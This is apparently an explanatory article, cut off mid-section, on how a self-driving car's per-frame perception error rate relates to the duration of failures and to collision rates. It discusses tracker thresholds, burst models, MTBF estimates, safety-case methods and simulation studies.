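# What a small per-frame error rate means for a self-driving car

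## From an error rate per frame to seconds of failure

A self-driving car's perception software uses sensor readings to identify and locate the cars, pedestrians, signs and lights on the road. It processes one frame at a time, typically 10 to 30 per second. A frame is one camera image or one scan by a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Researchers often measure the quality of this software by its per-frame error rate, the share of frames in which its output contains a specified kind of error. A rate of 0.1% means one wrong frame in a thousand. Whether that is good enough for a car depends on how the wrong frames are distributed over a drive and what is ahead of the car when they occur.

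### From the sensor to the brakes

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design shared by most self-driving cars as perceive, plan, act. Sensors feed the perception software, which builds a digital model of the surroundings. A planner chooses the next manoeuvre using only that model, and the steering, motor and brakes carry it out. The car therefore won't brake for an object that is missing from the model.

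Perception itself has stages. A detector finds objects in a single frame, and a classifier labels each one, for example as a "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Many neural networks do both at once. A tracker then links detections of the same object across successive frames to get its path and speed. *A Review of Tracking, Prediction and Decision Making Methods for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes this sequence as the basis of most methods for following objects in video. The planner needs the tracker because a single frame doesn't show where a car is heading.

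The software makes two main kinds of error. A missed detection (a false negative) is a failure to report a real object, and the usual danger is that the car doesn't slow down. A false alarm (a false positive) is a report of an object that isn't there. The car may then brake hard for nothing, and a vehicle close behind may run into it. The software can also misjudge distance and speed. Oboril and colleagues classify these errors by their effect. For example, placing another car farther away than it is creates much the same danger as missing it. False alarms are easier to notice than missed detections. A test driver feels the car stop or swerve for a phantom object, as *Failing to Learn* (2017) points out, but a missed detection can go unnoticed.

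Trackers use two thresholds to absorb many brief false alarms and missed detections. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, give recommended values for a system that runs at 30 frames a second. The tracker creates an object only after six frames of steady detection (0.2 seconds) and deletes it only after 60 frames without one (2 seconds). A false alarm in a single frame therefore never reaches the planner, and the tracker keeps a car ahead that the detector misses for one frame, extrapolating its position from its last estimated speed. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) has the same pair of rules, and the racing-car system in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) also treats an object as tracked only after a minimum number of detections. The thresholds vary a good deal between systems. *aUToTrack*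 (2019), a system for the SAE AutoDrive Challenge, starts a track from every observation, drops a new track after one miss, and drops an established track after five consecutive misses.

Both thresholds have drawbacks. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the car travels 3 metres while the tracker waits six frames. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) treats this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay, which it counts in frames from an object's first appearance to its detection. A tracker with a long memory keeps tracks of objects that have gone or never existed. Memory also doesn't help with an object that the detector has missed since the first frame, because the tracker has no track to extend.

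### Three arrangements of 3.6 seconds

Let *p* be the per-frame error rate, *f* the number of frames a second and *T* the driving time in seconds. The drive contains *fT* frames, of which *pfT* are wrong on average, and each wrong output stands for 1/*f* seconds until the next frame replaces it. The frame rate cancels:

expected time in error = *pfT* × 1/*f* = *pT*

With *p* at 0.1%, an hour of driving at 30 frames a second contains 108 wrong frames on average, which together last 3.6 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the hour contains an average of 36 wrong frames, each lasting three times as long, so the total is still 3.6 seconds. This average is the same even if errors cluster, so the errors don't have to be independent (equally likely whether or not another frame has just erred). An average rate is useful because halving it also halves the average time in error, for any pattern of failures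 and any amount of exposure (the driving time, distance or number of encounters over which errors can occur).

The total doesn't show how the wrong frames are distributed over time. For a car at 15 m/s, the 3.6 seconds might consist of 108 single frames scattered over the hour, with the car covering half a metre during each. They might instead form six bursts, or unbroken runs, of 18 wrong frames, each lasting 0.6 seconds and covering 9 metres. Or they could form one burst of 108 frames, during which the car travels 54 metres. Oboril and colleagues compare two more extreme cases in 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each. Both produce an error rate of 0.5, but the researchers concede that the two cases differ greatly in practice.

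Suppose that the detector misses a car standing 60 metres ahead and that no tracker fills in the missing detections. Oboril and colleagues illustrate rear-end collisions with a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. With those values, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 22 metres to stop. A single wrong frame uses up half a metre of the 60. A burst of 0.6 seconds uses up 9 metres and leaves 51, which is more than enough. A burst of 3.6 seconds leaves only 6 metres, and the car reaches the obstacle before it starts to brake. Even a 0.6-second burst leaves too little room if it begins 25 metres from the obstacle with the car still at 15 m/s, because only 16 metres then remain.

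A tracker can reduce the time the planner goes without an object, provided it was already tracking that object. At 30 frames a second, a tracker with the 60-frame rule bridges all of an 18-frame burst, but a 108-frame burst outlasts it by 48 frames, or 1.6 seconds. Under a five-frame rule, even the 18-frame burst leaves the planner without the object for 13 frames. The extrapolated position is also a guess, which will be poor if the car ahead brakes during the gap.

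Duration also matters for false alarms. In the German motorway traffic that Oboril and colleagues analysed, a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it lasts more than a second and keeps the car in an emergency stop. A one-second false alarm leads to a collision with severe or fatal injuries only if the vehicle behind is following at less than 20 metres at 130 km/h.

So single wrong frames are usually harmless, as long as they are isolated. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which detections alternated from one frame to the next, so no error needed to last longer than a frame. In 52.4% of those runs the car's braking oscillated, with repeated switches between acceleration and deceleration beyond 2 m/s² within 1.5 seconds. The share rose to 61.2% when another car cut in. However, a detector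 that flickers this way is wrong about half the time while the flicker lasts, far more often than one frame in a thousand. A planner behind a tracker with a long memory also would not receive the flicker in that form.

Whether an error can do harm also depends on what is around the car. If the road ahead is empty, the software has no obstacle to miss. Missing a car that is pulling away in front may have no consequence, and a phantom in the next lane may trigger no manoeuvre. Oboril and colleagues therefore call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about an emergency manoeuvre. Similarly, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, count a miss as hazardous only within a region of interest around the car's path. If a relevant object is in the path for a tenth of the hour, and errors are no more frequent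 then than at other times, only 0.36 of the 3.6 seconds can do harm. But if the detector fails mostly in dense traffic, when relevant objects are more often in the path, multiplying by a tenth understates the danger.

### Bursts as a two-state chain

Scattered single-frame errors and one solid block of errors are both artificial extremes. *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel* (Edgar Gilbert, 1960) provides a model for patterns between these extremes. It comes from telecommunications, where radio static and switching noise cause bursts of errors that independent trials fail to simulate. Gilbert's channel moves between a good state and a bad one. In the simplest version, which is enough here, every frame in the bad state is wrong and every frame in the good state is right. The chance of a wrong frame then depends only on whether the previous frame was wrong, so the sequence is a two-state Markov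 chain.

Let *a* be the chance that a wrong frame follows a right one, and *b* the chance that a right frame follows a wrong one. Once a burst has begun, it ends after each frame with probability *b*. It therefore lasts *n* frames or more with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹, and its mean length *L* is 1/*b* frames. Over a long drive, bursts must begin as often as they end. A beginning is a right frame with a wrong one after it, which happens at a rate of (1 − *p*)*a* per frame; an end is a wrong frame with a right one after it, at a rate of *pb*. Hence

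(1 − *p*)*a* = *pb* = *p*/*L*

and bursts begin at a rate of *p*/*L* per frame. Two numbers, the error rate and the mean burst length, fix everything else in the model.

With *p* = 0.001 and *L* = 10, a burst begins once in 10,000 frames on average. An hour at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so it contains an average of 10.8 bursts, each lasting a third of a second on average. A burst reaches 15 frames with probability 0.9¹⁴, or 0.229, so about 2.5 bursts an hour last at least half a second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. If errors were independent at the same rate, a run of 15 wrong frames would start at any given frame with probability 0.001¹⁵, or 10⁻⁴⁵, so no fleet would ever encounter one. The results differ because the frame after a wrong one is also wrong with probability 0.9 in the chain, compared with 0.001 under independence.

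The table gives the hourly numbers for several mean burst lengths. Every row has an error rate of 0.1% and an expected 3.6 seconds in error.

| Mean burst length | Bursts an hour | Of 15 frames (0.5 s) or more | Of 60 frames (2 s) or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (independent errors) | 108 | practically none | practically none |
| 10 frames | 10.8 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 30 frames | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
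| 108 frames | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

When the mean burst length rises from 10 to 30 frames, the number of half-second failures hardly changes, because longer bursts are also rarer. But two-second failures, which outlast the tracker described above that waits longer, go from about one every 46 hours to about one every two hours. Which row is worse depends on how long a failure the particular car can survive.

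Recorded data contradict the first row. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, state that detections at nearby time steps are highly correlated, because the features of an object and its surroundings that determine whether a detector finds it change little between frames. In one example from the KITTI collection of recorded drives, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three time steps and then finds it again. Motro and Ghosh suspect that the detector missed the car because of its distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light.

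Their remedy adds a two-state chain to the tracker, which marks each object as currently detectable or not. Suppose the tracker has followed this car for some time and puts the probability that it exists at 0.999, and the detector misses 5% of frames. After three misses in a row, a tracker that treats them as independent multiplies together three factors of 0.05 and lowers the probability that the car exists to 0.11. A tracker that allows for persistence lowers it only to 0.875. The assumption of independence is therefore an error in the software as well as in the statistics, because it makes the tracker drop real cars too soon. Over ten KITTI scenes, the change raised a standard tracking score only modestly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one, so the example of the lost car is a better guide to how the problem arises than to how often it does.

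The chain also does not account for how long a burst has already lasted, so a failure is as likely to end in its fiftieth frame as in its second. A real failure that lasts as long as a patch of fog may not behave this way, and two detectors with the same *p* and *L* can then differ in their longest bursts. With only two states, the chain also cannot represent the signs that a failure is coming. *TRIM* (2026) notes that failures often develop gradually, as one object slides behind another or a sensor degrades, but that monitors for lidar detectors operate on one frame at a time. In its tests, a monitor that followed the detector's internal activity over several frames distinguished coming misses from successes better than a matched single-frame monitor. The chain is still useful because it lets an experimenter vary the length of failures while keeping the error rate fixed, as *Modeling Perception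 Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) does in simulation.

Burst length is fairly easy to report. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras (sensors that register changes in brightness), records whether each target was detected or missed in each frame, then reports the longest run of misses as a share of the time the target was present. The same method would work for any road recording with every frame labelled.

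### Rates per frame, per encounter and per hour

Test engineers measure errors per frame, but crash rates are per hour or per mile. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues give sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues object that the template gives no way to get from the detection rate to the crash rate.

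An error rate per frame can be converted to seconds of failure by looking at encounters, where an encounter is one car's approach to one obstacle, sign or junction. Say an encounter lasts 100 frames, a little over three seconds, and the error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, about one encounter in ten contains a wrong frame, and nearly always just one. If errors come in blocks as long as an encounter, 999 encounters in a thousand can be flawless and the remaining one wrong in every frame. A detector with block errors would therefore rank far ahead of one with independent errors if we counted encounters with any error, but behind it if we counted encounters that the detector failed throughout.

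Salay and colleagues do this conversion for a lidar detector called PointPillars and a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. The system runs at 10 frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Using a physical analysis and simulation, they find that in the worst case, a crash can result if braking is interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, starting 19.65 metres from the stopped car. Adding the nine misses it takes for the tracker to drop the stopped car gives a minimum of 14 missed frames for a crash, out of at most 55 in the approach.

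On KITTI recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes. Salay and colleagues raise this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and assume that misses are independent. They calculate that the probability of missing the car in 14 or more of 55 frames is then at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. The measured rate for crowded scenes was lower, at 4.5%, but it came from only 67 frames, so the allowance for sampling error raises it to 11% and the bound on the probability to 2.06 × 10⁻³. Weighting the two bounds by how common each kind of scene is gives an overall bound of about one in 10,000 per encounter. Roughly nine-tenths of this comes from the crowded scenes, so the overall bound reflects a shortage of data more than any known weakness of the detector.

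If there is a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, a car travelling at 40 km/h has 80 encounters an hour. That gives a bound of about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in 125 hours. The detector's miss rate of 5.2% per frame and its crash bounds of 0.01% per encounter and 0.8% per hour therefore can't be used interchangeably.

Part of this calculation overstates the risk, since it counts any 14 misses as a crash, including scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. But the calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which understates the risk. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits typical cars, but that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. In the extreme case, the 5.2% consists wholly of cars that the detector never finds. The rate per frame is unchanged, but the rate per encounter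 is now also 5.2%, some 500 times the bound, and 80 encounters an hour would lead to about four crashes. Real detectors lie somewhere between these cases, and we cannot tell where from the rate per frame.

Two error rates can't be compared until "error" is defined. If a system follows an object in all frames but one, a test may count that frame as a miss or deliberately ignore it as irrelevant to driving. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) recommends that testers decide this in advance. Denominators also differ. The false alarm rate in *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* is a share of all reported detections, not of frames. Bloomfield and colleagues list some scores that add up errors over all frames and others that give the proportion of objects a system consistently identified or consistently missed. The proportion consistently missed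 is closer to what a driver would want to know.

An error rate such as 0.1% per frame determines the total time in error, but not how long each failure lasts, what conditions it occurs under, or whether it recurs when a car meets the same obstacle again.

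## How 17 missed frames become a collision rate

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel Labs and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted to use the error rate of a car's perception software to calculate how often the car would crash. They express the result as a mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time between failures, where a failure is a collision with severe or fatal injuries. A German government ethics commission held that automated cars should be licensed only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues suggest aiming for a car 10 to 100 times better than a human driver.

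### One rate times one probability

In their model, a collision needs a perception error and a traffic situation in which that error does damage. Oboril and colleagues assume that the two are independent and multiply them:

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × probability of a dangerous traffic situation

The MTBF is one divided by the collision rate.

The calculation excludes harmless errors. An error is safety-relevant if it changes an emergency decision, and severe if it can also cause a collision in class S2 or S3 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard's severity scale runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal). As a rule of thumb, Oboril and colleagues put a collision in S2 or S3 if the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

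Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distance a car should keep, determines which misses in a recording are safety-relevant. A miss counts if the car ahead is closer than the safe distance but the software places it beyond that distance. A car that the detector doesn't report at all is treated as infinitely far away.

The probability of a dangerous situation comes from HighD, a collection of 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Oboril and colleagues treat the traffic as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if it is slower and so close that the following car could reach it within five seconds. This was the case for 30.8% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. Weighting each figure by the share of driving time in that speed range gives

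0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199

So about one severe miss in five would coincide with a dangerous situation. The paper's text also gives this total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, but its error rates follow from 0.199. The motorway calculation leaves out false alarms because they matter there only if they last more than a second.

Oboril and colleagues base their human baseline on 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about 2.5 billion hours, or one severe accident every 1.3 × 10⁵ hours, which they round to 10⁵ when setting targets. To reach an MTBF of 10⁵ hours, a car may have at most 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses an hour, or one every 20,000 hours. The limit is one every 200,000 hours for an MTBF of 10⁶ hours, and one every two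 million hours for 10⁷.

These limits are, if anything, too loose, because the human figure includes every kind of severe motorway accident, while the model covers only a car following another in its lane. A car that only just met the human target in lane following would have no allowance left for accidents involving merging, lane changes or debris.

### Seventeen frames or three misses

Oboril and colleagues then calculate in the other direction, from measured errors to an MTBF. They test PointPillars, the lidar detector that Salay and colleagues also used, on recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The recordings contain 25,200 frames in 1.4 hours, or five frames a second. The detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames (3.4 seconds) in total, or 0.067% of the frames.

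Seventeen missed frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 an hour. (The paper gives the unit as "errors/second", which is impossible at five frames a second.) Multiplying that rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions an hour, or a mean time between failures of about 1,500 seconds, close to the 1,523 seconds that Oboril and colleagues report.

But this counts one collision several times. If the detector loses a car for six frames in a dangerous situation, the calculation records six collisions, although the self-driving car can hit the other car only once. The model also assumes that errors follow a Poisson distribution, which is normally used for events that occur independently at a steady rate. Errors in successive frames aren't independent when the detector is missing the same car. If we count the three misses instead of the 17 frames, the rate is 2.1 an hour and the MTBF rises to about 2.3 hours.

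| What is counted | Severe misses an hour | Collisions an hour | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 frames | 12.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 hours |
| 3 events | 2.1 | 0.43 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 events, low end of 95% interval | 0.4 | 0.09 | 11 hours |
| 3 events, high end of 95% interval | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 hours |

The last two rows show how uncertain a rate based on three events is. Even if the misses occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 6.3 an hour, a fourteenfold range. Treating the 17 frames as independent would shrink the range to less than threefold, but the added precision would be false because the recording still contains only three failures. Using 0.176 instead of 0.199 matters much less, raising the event-based MTBF from 2.3 to 2.7 hours.

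This detector falls far short of the human baseline either way, by a factor of about 300,000 if we count frames and 56,000 if we count events. The choice matters more when comparing two detectors. Suppose a second detector also misses 17 frames, but each in isolation. The two are equally good by frames, but the second is almost six times worse by events, even though each of its misses lasts only a fifth of a second and a car could survive it more easily. Counting events gives a momentary failure the same weight as a long one, and counting frames treats one long failure as many collisions.

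Oboril and colleagues acknowledge leaving duration out, treating every frame as a new situation, and plan to add it in later work. They also present the example as an illustration of the method. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds around 90% of objects, and they expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better. Because the Lyft recordings lack detailed speeds, they assume that the car ahead stands still and the self-driving car travels at the speed limit, a worst case that makes the MTBF too short.

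Other simplifications could make the estimate too long or too short. The errors come from Lyft's recordings and the traffic comes from German motorways, because no large enough public collection of motorway sensor data existed. Human drivers produced that traffic, and a self-driving car may keep different distances. The two factors may also overlap, because a miss counts as severe only if the car ahead is within the safe distance, which is already a condition on the traffic. If they do, multiplying by 0.199 discounts some misses twice.

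### From missed frames to a hazardous sequence

Salay and colleagues account for how long errors last by working backward from the crash. They work within a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For each dangerous scenario, they ask what sequence of perception errors would make the car crash and how often the detector produces such a sequence. They call a scenario paired with such a sequence a hazardous misperception pattern. For example, a car waiting to turn left might miss an oncoming vehicle, or misjudge its speed, for enough frames to start turning.

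The contribution of one pattern to the crash rate is a product of three probabilities:

P(crash, given the scenario and the sequence) × P(sequence, given the scenario) × P(scenario)

In the stopped-car example from the previous section, Salay and colleagues cautiously set the first probability to 1. The second is their bound of about one in 10,000 approaches. The third, the chance that any given frame is the last of such an approach, is 0.0022. The product is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which matches that section's hourly bound. Adding the rates for all the patterns, plus an allowance for unlisted scenarios, gives a limit for the whole detector. A developer can use this limit as an error budget to decide where to focus effort.

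The second probability is the difficult step, because tests measure errors in single frames and the crash depends on a sequence of frames. Salay and colleagues therefore require an explicit formula that links single-frame errors to sequences, and they allow it to change with the cause of the errors. If rain makes the detector misplace an oncoming car, they consider it reasonable to treat the errors in successive frames as independent. But if the car's reflective surface causes the errors, the problem persists through every frame, and a formula that assumes independence would be wrong.

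In the car that Salay and colleagues analyse, a crash takes at least 1.4 seconds of missed frames, most of which the tracker fills in. The three misses in the Lyft recordings averaged 1.1 seconds. Depending on how the 17 frames were divided among them, possibly none would have caused a crash in that car at its maximum speed of 40 km/h, though the same misses could be fatal at motorway speed.

The method is useful for software that engineers retrain often. The scenarios and hazardous sequences depend on the car and its surroundings, so a new version of the detector requires new single-frame measurements but not a new argument. However, someone must find the hazardous sequences for every scenario, and Salay and colleagues work through only one scenario.

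### Duration in two later models

Two later models by researchers at City, University of London and Intel do include how long a miss lasts. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) represents driving as movement between a few states. The car is in normal conditions until a hazard appears, which the software either recognises or overlooks. An overlooked hazard can lead to an accident or disappear, or the software can recognise it late, when an accident may be unavoidable.

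Popov and colleagues test whether it matters how long the software overlooks a hazard. They set the mean delay to 20, 40 and 80 frames, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 seconds at 25 frames a second, and the three curves for the probability of an accident coincide. Delays ten times longer make no visible difference either, and the researchers conclude that developers don't need to estimate the delay precisely.

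That conclusion depends on how they built the model. In the motorway data they use, a hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends and lasts about 4 seconds, so a car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours. If the software overlooks one in 10,000, it overlooks about 150 hazards. With the lower of the accident probabilities the researchers try, each overlooked hazard has about a 0.00011 chance of leading to an accident. The total probability of an accident is therefore about 1.6%, in line with the "almost 2%" they report. This calculation doesn't use the duration of the miss. The duration determines how long the car spends in the overlooked state, but the chance that the state ends in an accident is a fixed input.

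On a real road, that chance would depend on how long the miss lasts. At 115 km/h, in the middle of the study's speed range, a car travels 26 metres in 0.8 seconds and 102 metres in 3.2 seconds. So the overlapping curves are not evidence that a car can tolerate long misses.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues extend the model to eight driving states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not. The mean detection delay now varies by state, from 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, but the chance of an accident after a delay is still a separate input. They again find that the delay has a negligible effect compared with failures of the software that decides how to drive.

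In the extension, for the same probability of overlooking a hazard, misses add most to the risk of a serious accident in fast driving between intersections, and less in fast driving through them. Popov and colleagues suggest that detailed models of individual traffic scenes could supply the accident probabilities they had to assume. Such a model could give the duration of a miss a real effect by making the accident probability rise with duration and fall with the distance to the obstacle.

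### How many errors would have mattered

The frame counts above include only errors that Oboril and colleagues judged severe, but ordinary benchmarks also count harmless ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many errors are harmless from how hard a car would have had to brake because of each one.

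The paper tests three detection and tracking systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In each frame, it matches reported objects to annotated ones up to two metres away. Annotated objects without a match are misses, and reports without a match are false alarms. Consecutive errors on the same object count as one error event. A filter then checks whether the object and the car could collide within five seconds if each sped up, slowed down or steered moderately.

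For a miss, Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking needed to avoid a collision in each frame and keep the highest value. They call the miss critical if that value is at least 4 m/s². For a false alarm, they multiply the average braking by its duration, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily, and set the threshold at 2.5 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below these thresholds.

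The true share of harmless errors could be higher, because the filter doesn't account for lanes. On nuScenes, about 90% of the critical misses of cars involved vehicles outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Many of these, such as oncoming cars on the other side of the road, probably posed no danger.

But the calculation also has a bias in the other direction. The car in a recording doesn't react to the detector under test, so it slows down for obstacles that the detector has missed. In one Argoverse 2 drive, a system called BEVFusion loses a car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The braking needed never exceeds 2.4 m/s², well below the threshold for a critical miss, because both cars slow down and stop. A car that relied on BEVFusion alone might not have slowed down. The 65–93% is therefore the share of errors that demanded little braking on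 the recorded drive, not the share that a self-driving car would survive. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify a car.

Duration affects the score of a false alarm but not that of a miss, which receives the score of its worst frame. A false alarm that lasted 24 frames at 1.46 m/s² scores 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted three frames at 6.4 m/s² scores only 9.5 m/s. Ranking systems by this score can give a different result from ranking them by the number of false alarms. On nuScenes, the system AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but its phantoms would have reduced speed by more in total (about 60,000 m/s versus about 40,000 m/s).

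Severity also depends on what the car would hit. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) proposes a safety score that multiplies two numbers for each missed object. The first reflects how soon or how closely the object and the car would meet, and the second reflects the likely injuries, estimated from accident data that include the car's speed and the age of a struck pedestrian. The score gives the worst object 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, so a detector can't make up for missing a pedestrian in front of the car by finding a row of parked cars, as it could with a simple average over all objects.

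### Errors per decision

Comparisons with human drivers often use another denominator, the decision. In a set of slides, Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, starts from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of human driving in the United States. He assumes that a driver makes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in good conditions, such as on a motorway in daylight, and 100 in difficult ones. Dividing the death rate by these numbers gives a maximum miss rate for machine perception of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per decision in good conditions and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in difficult ones. Lala considers a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent for most machine-learning algorithms, but that is about 1,800 to 180,000 times these limits.

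In *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vance (2022) sets an even higher standard. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10¹⁰ is fatal. Vance calls this a rough estimate but is confident that, under any reasonable assumptions, humans are many orders of magnitude more reliable than machine-learning models.

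These figures differ by a factor of up to 550 because they assume different numbers of decisions, but the death rate behind them is practically the same. A driver who makes 100 decisions a mile at 55 miles an hour makes 5,500 an hour, and dividing Lala's hourly death rate by 5,500 gives Vance's one in 10¹⁰. Lala suspects that critical decisions in difficult driving come every few seconds, which would tighten his limit by more than a factor of ten without changing the death rate.

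A more basic objection comes from a reader's comment on Vance's essay. Drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. They make many more decisions than that, and can easily correct most of the wrong ones. A driver who drifts towards the next lane steers back, and one who doesn't recognise something ahead can slow down until it becomes clear. One in 10¹⁰ is therefore an estimate of how often a human error goes uncorrected and kills someone. It doesn't measure how often humans misjudge what they see, which another commenter suspects they do more often than machines when they have less than a second to look.

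The human figure counts only the errors that remain after correction, while a detector's error rate includes errors that the rest of the perception software can correct. A correct detection in the next frame can replace a wrong one, and a tracker can fill in a missed one. This difference doesn't show that self-driving cars are as safe as humans, and the estimated mean time between failures of a few hours for PointPillars would be dismal by any standard. But it does suggest counting the errors that persist until the car can no longer brake or steer in time. It makes sense to measure these per approach to an obstacle and per hour of driving, because the number of frames in an hour depends on the camera and the number of decisions depends on who is counting.

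## Short and long gaps in detection, in simulation and in the Tempe crash

To find out how long a car can go without seeing an obstacle, researchers need a test in which the car keeps moving while its software is wrong. Piazzoni and colleagues built one in a simulator. Simulating realistic camera and lidar signals takes a great deal of computing power, so they removed the perception software and put a perception error model in its place. This model takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds errors of a chosen kind, and passes the altered list to the planner. In simplified notation,

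response of the car = *DP*(*W* + *E*)

where *W* is the true list, *E* is the error, and *DP* (for "driving policy") is the planning software. The researchers choose *E*, so they can keep the planner the same and vary only the errors.

### Following a car to a red light

The planner came from Apollo 3.5, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and the simulator was LGSVL. Both are open source. In the main experiment, the simulated car approaches a slower vehicle on a straight road and follows it to a red light. The vehicle ahead averages 7, 10 or 15 m/s. In each frame, the error model either hides this vehicle from the planner or reports it correctly, switching between the two with the two-state chain described earlier.

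Piazzoni and colleagues varied the long-run share of time in which the vehicle appears in the planner's input, from 0 to 100%. They also varied the average time the chain stays in a state before switching, up to 10 seconds. They ran each experiment at least 30 times because the chain is random.

At a share of 75%, for example, the gaps might average 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres, or 3 seconds, in which it travels 45 metres.

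Collisions became less common as the planner received detections of the vehicle in more frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the longest gap in detection during a run had a much larger effect. Even when the planner rarely received a detection, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough.

These gaps are in the list that reaches the planner, so they correspond to the misses a tracker couldn't fill in. With a tracker that remembers objects for two seconds, a three-second gap in this experiment would correspond to about five seconds of misses by the detector. The 75% is therefore not a target for a detector, and it comes from one planner in one kind of traffic.

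The experiment doesn't fully separate the two measures either. A run in which the planner rarely receives a detection of the vehicle will usually also contain a long gap, and the longest gap is counted the same way whether it begins 100 metres from the vehicle or 20. Still, a plateau at 75% would be hard to explain if only the share of missed frames mattered.

The length of a miss made almost no difference in the models by Popov and colleagues, but in their intersection model, no accident can happen while the software fails to detect a hazard. In the simulator, however, the car can hit the vehicle ahead during a miss.

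### Error models fitted to recorded drives

The misses in these experiments were invented. In a follow-up paper, *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted the errors to real recordings. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes, and compared its output with the objects that human annotators had marked. They tested the camera alone, lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together.

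For each set-up, the researchers divided the area around the car into zones, using 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres wide, and sorted objects into four levels of visibility. They gave each combination of zone and visibility its own two-state chain for misses and its own distribution of position errors. Some zones contained few objects, so they smoothed the estimates using neighbouring zones.

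They then tested each error model 500 times in each of three situations, with a newer version of Apollo. They considered coming within a metre of the obstacle as serious as a collision. With the camera model, the car came that close in 99.2% of runs with a pedestrian crossing the road, 61.6% of runs behind a slower vehicle, and 59.0% of runs that combined the two. It never did with the other two models.

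The camera model's failures with the pedestrian came from errors in position rather than gaps in detection. The model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, but it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner didn't predict a collision. It could detect the pedestrian that often despite these errors partly because the researchers accepted a reported object as a match if it was up to 10 metres from the real one, so a pedestrian reported in the wrong lane still counted as detected.

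In the earlier experiments, random position errors of up to 12% of the distance made little difference to a car approaching a crossing pedestrian. The two studies used different software and scenario details, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a planner may cope with invented errors but not with errors fitted to a real perception system.

The nuScenes annotators marked objects only twice a second, so the fitted models contain no information about gaps shorter than half a second. The models also don't simulate false alarms. The researchers didn't run tests with a physical car, which would be needed to check fully whether the models make the simulated car behave like a real one. They are more guarded about gap length than they were in 2020, writing that long intervals may raise "slightly higher safety concerns than sporadic episodes".

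### A pedestrian detected in every frame

In one case from the 2020 experiments, frequent, brief errors were the dangerous ones. A pedestrian crosses in front of the car, away from any crosswalk. The planner always receives the pedestrian's correct position, but in each frame the tracking software has some probability of treating the pedestrian as a new object and discarding the earlier positions.

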